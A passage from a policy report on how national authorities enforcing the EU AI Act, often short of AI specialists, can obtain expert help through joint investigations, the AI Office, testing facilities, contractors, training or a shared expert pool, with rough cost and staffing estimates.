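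Data protection authorities say they already have relevant experience. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, wrote that they had "been active" on AI because personal data is a core element of the technology (EDPB (2024)). This general claim came from the authorities' own body while governments were choosing their AI supervisors, and it does not include the number of specialists. A lawyer who has fined a company for misusing personal data has relevant experience but may not be able to analyse a training set.

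The law firm CMS is more pessimistic and suspects that source code may be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. That is plausible, but it is a legal commentator's judgement, and CMS was arguing that authorities should rarely get access to source code.

The German staffing plan lists the civil service grade of each post, which indicates the level of education required but not the subject, such as statistics or law. Academic work has a similar gap. Cabas Arráiz's 2026 study of 30 countries mapped which authorities governments had chosen but did not cover their staff's skills.

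Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. According to the European Commission, the AI Board's sub-group on standards has already surveyed national delegations about which technical standards they need, collecting one consolidated answer from each. It could survey them about skills in the same way. The Commission could learn even more by sending every authority the same invented report on the melanoma software, with the test data, and seeing how many found the cause within seven days.

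### Where an authority can get help

An authority without specialists can get help in several ways. National authorities can also consult the experts on the Scientific Panel, which the table leaves out, though they may have to pay a fee and wait up to two weeks.

| Source of help | What the authority must do | Who pays | How long it takes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation | Propose one on a category of high-risk AI systems that poses a serious risk in at least two countries | Article 74 doesn't say | No time limit | No practical use yet |
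| Information about a general-purpose model | Try to obtain it alone, then send the AI Office a reasoned request | Article 75 doesn't say | Up to 30 days | No practical use yet |
| Commission's powers over models | Show that their use is necessary and proportionate | Article 88 doesn't say | No time limit | Available, but no request confirmed |
| Investigation by the AI Office of a system in its remit | Send a reasoned request through the national contact point | Article 75 doesn't say | Up to four months for a decision | Available, but no request confirmed |
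| EU testing support structure | Ask for a test or advice | Article 84 doesn't say | No time limit | No structure confirmed |
| Research institute or contractor | Agree a contract | Normally the authority | Weeks or months, unless a contract already exists | Depends on the country |
| Training | Enrol staff | Normally the employer | Depends on the course | Some courses on offer |

The first two concern high-risk AI systems, so national authorities can't practice them on real cases until the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027.

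#### Joint investigations

Several national authorities can investigate jointly, with or without the Commission. If the melanoma software failed in both Portugal and Germany, German analysts could test the software while Portuguese inspectors visited clinics. The Portuguese staff would also learn how to test it, which makes joint investigations one of the better ways to spread skills.

But the condition of a serious risk in at least two countries means someone must already have recognised the problem. An authority that can't tell a software fault from a doctor's mistake may never propose an investigation. The AI Office must provide "coordination support", which could mean organising the work without contributing any technologists.

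#### Help with general-purpose models

When a national authority asks for information about a model, the AI Office supplies whatever it considers relevant, according to the European Commission. This spares the authority a dispute with the company that made the model, but the authority's staff still have to understand the information. Test results are of little use to them if they can't spot missing data, such as a gap in a table of melanoma results.

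Under Article 88, a national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models. In the Spanish hiring-tool case, the Commission could evaluate the model and save the authority much of the technical work. The article sets no deadline, so an evaluation could come months after the authority has had to act.

If the suspected breach involves a system that the AI Office supervises, the request leads to a transfer of the case rather than a loan of experts. The national authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules the company may have broken and explain the suspicion. It must then help the AI Office if asked. The amended Article 75 requires national authorities to assist with inspections on their territory, and the AI Office must have a national authority's help to access a public body's data or AI system. A small authority could therefore have to spend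 staff time helping the AI Office when it needs help itself.

#### Testing support structures

The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", in effect a laboratory or group of laboratories that works for public authorities. It also requires these structures to give independent technical or scientific advice when an authority asks for it. According to EuroAccess, a guide to EU funding, they would also test products on request and develop new methods of analysis. The European Commission's *Recital 152* says they are meant to reinforce the member states' capacities, so they are the source of help that best fits an authority without its own specialists.

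By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated a Union AI testing support structure, and Article 84 of the AI Act sets no deadline for doing so. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* describes a €1.5 million pilot that the Commission planned in order to develop testing procedures, try them on real AI systems, advise authorities and train their staff. The Commission invited bids between February and May 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether any bidder received the money.

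In July 2026, the Commission adopted an action plan that may fill part of the gap. It includes a call to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence*. Because the plan is about cybersecurity, the new evaluators might be very good at investigating security breaches but lack expertise in other areas, such as medical imaging. It is also unclear whether national authorities could use these evaluators.

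A laboratory needs computing power as well as people. In slides for national officials, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission noted that a simple rule-based system can run on standard servers, but that assessing general-purpose AI takes large clusters of specialised chips. The Commission was comparing the needs of private bodies that certify products, but an authority repeating their tests would need similar equipment. Few small countries could justify buying it for one or two cases a year.

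#### Research institutes and contractors

An authority can borrow skills it needs only rarely from a university or public research institute. The terms depend on national law and the contract, and it is unconfirmed which authorities already have standing agreements. Some governments are setting up similar support within the state, as Ireland is doing with its new AI office.

The AI Office itself uses contractors. In July 2025, it opened a €9 million tender, divided into six lots, for technical help in monitoring general-purpose models, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). This help is for the AI Office, not national authorities, and the budget was six times that of the pilot meant to help all 27 countries. Bidders had more than five weeks to prepare offers, so a national authority with seven days to take measures needs a contract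 in place before the incident, with experts who have already agreed to confidentiality rules.

For a small country, contractors can be cheaper than employees. In the earlier example, a full inquiry took an assumed 600 hours of specialist work. At an assumed rate of €100 an hour, that costs €60,000, compared with about €101,000 a year for one of the Commission's external employees. A contractor is therefore cheaper for one inquiry a year but not for two, and an employee can also help with triage. Contractors may also have conflicts of interest, because the firms that know how to test AI often want AI companies as clients.

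#### Training and exchange

Training is the easiest kind of help for authorities to get. The European Institute of Public Administration runs a hybrid course on AI risks intended partly for national market surveillance authorities. The course is also meant for project managers, lawyers, data protection officers and IT staff, so it is unlikely to teach participants how to analyse a training set. According to the communications firm LOBA, EUSAiR, an EU project on AI testing environments, is also due to offer training for regulators.

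A short course can still change the outcome of a case. An inspector who has learned to ask for results broken down by patient group would find the gap in the melanoma data, even if someone else had to explain it. Many inspectors could learn to do this in a day or two, but learning to investigate a model independently takes years.

Authorities can also learn from each other. In July 2025, the AI Office asked each country to nominate one technical-level representative and one substitute for a new group of market surveillance authorities (European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025)). Both were to come from the authority serving as the country's contact point. In the Netherlands, where the draft law involves ten authorities, the other nine would learn of the discussions second-hand.

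The AI Board meets too rarely to help with an urgent case. Its meeting on 18 November 2026 was its fourth of the year and its tenth overall. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the September agenda included recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance. Researchers cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describe the Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

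### One shared pool or 27 small teams

The main objection to borrowing experts is that several authorities may need the same few people at once. Supporters of a shared pool reply that specialists are too scarce for every country to keep its own, and that most specialists in a small country would rarely have an incident to investigate.

A shared pool could require fewer AI specialists than employing one in each country. Suppose that in any week, each of the 27 countries has a one-in-ten chance of needing a specialist for the whole week. If every country employs its own, each specialist spends, on average, nine weeks out of ten on other work. An average of only 2.7 countries need a specialist in the same week, and a shared pool of six would be too small in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than one week a year.

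That result assumes that any specialist can handle any case. If the pool instead had three security specialists and three data analysts, and half the cases needed each kind, each group would be too small in about 4% of weeks. Some country would then have to wait in roughly four weeks of the year. If cases called for all ten kinds of technologist in the AI Office's July call, a pool of six would have no one for some of them.

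The calculation also assumes that incidents in different countries are unrelated, and the objection is strongest here. If a company releases a faulty update to a widely used model, ten authorities may receive reports about it in the same week, and six specialists can't run ten separate inquiries. But the authorities would largely be asking the same question, and one good test of the model could answer much of it for all of them. A pool would handle this better than ten small teams that each repeat the test, provided that the authorities notice the connection and agree to share the results.

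Several serious, unrelated incidents at once would be harder to manage, especially if the AI Office had a crisis of its own. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists supporting national authorities as one of the office's official tasks, but in the autumn of 2026 the office was already occupied with cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic. If national authorities had been receiving reports about high-risk AI systems at the time, those reports would have competed with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases for the same technologists.

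In slides for national officials, the Commission estimates that the AI Office needs 53 full-time equivalents for its new supervision work, and that the same work would take 117 if it stayed with the member states. Centralising the work would therefore save 64 full-time equivalents, or 55%. The Commission produced the estimate to support its own proposal, so it had an interest in a large saving. The estimate also covers only work that the AI Office takes over completely. Pooling specialists by lending them to 27 authorities would save less, because each authority would still have to run its own case and explain it to the specialists.

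The different sources of help may also depend on the same people, because the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, contractors and any future testing structure all need specialists from a European market that is already short of them. A new testing laboratory would add little capacity if it hired its staff from the AI Office.

Sharing a pool of experts between countries makes better use of rare skills, such as reconstructing a break-in or evaluating a large model. But it is a poor substitute for basic AI knowledge in each country, because someone there must first notice that a case needs an expert and explain why. Article 70(3) also requires staff to be "permanently available", which makes it hard for a government to argue that occasional visits from outside experts are enough.

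Access to the pool of experts matters as much as its size. No formal procedure in the AI Act guarantees that an authority will get expert help within its seven-day deadline. Malta would probably benefit more from a guarantee that a specialist would join a video call within 48 hours than from having twice as many specialists who might arrive a month later.
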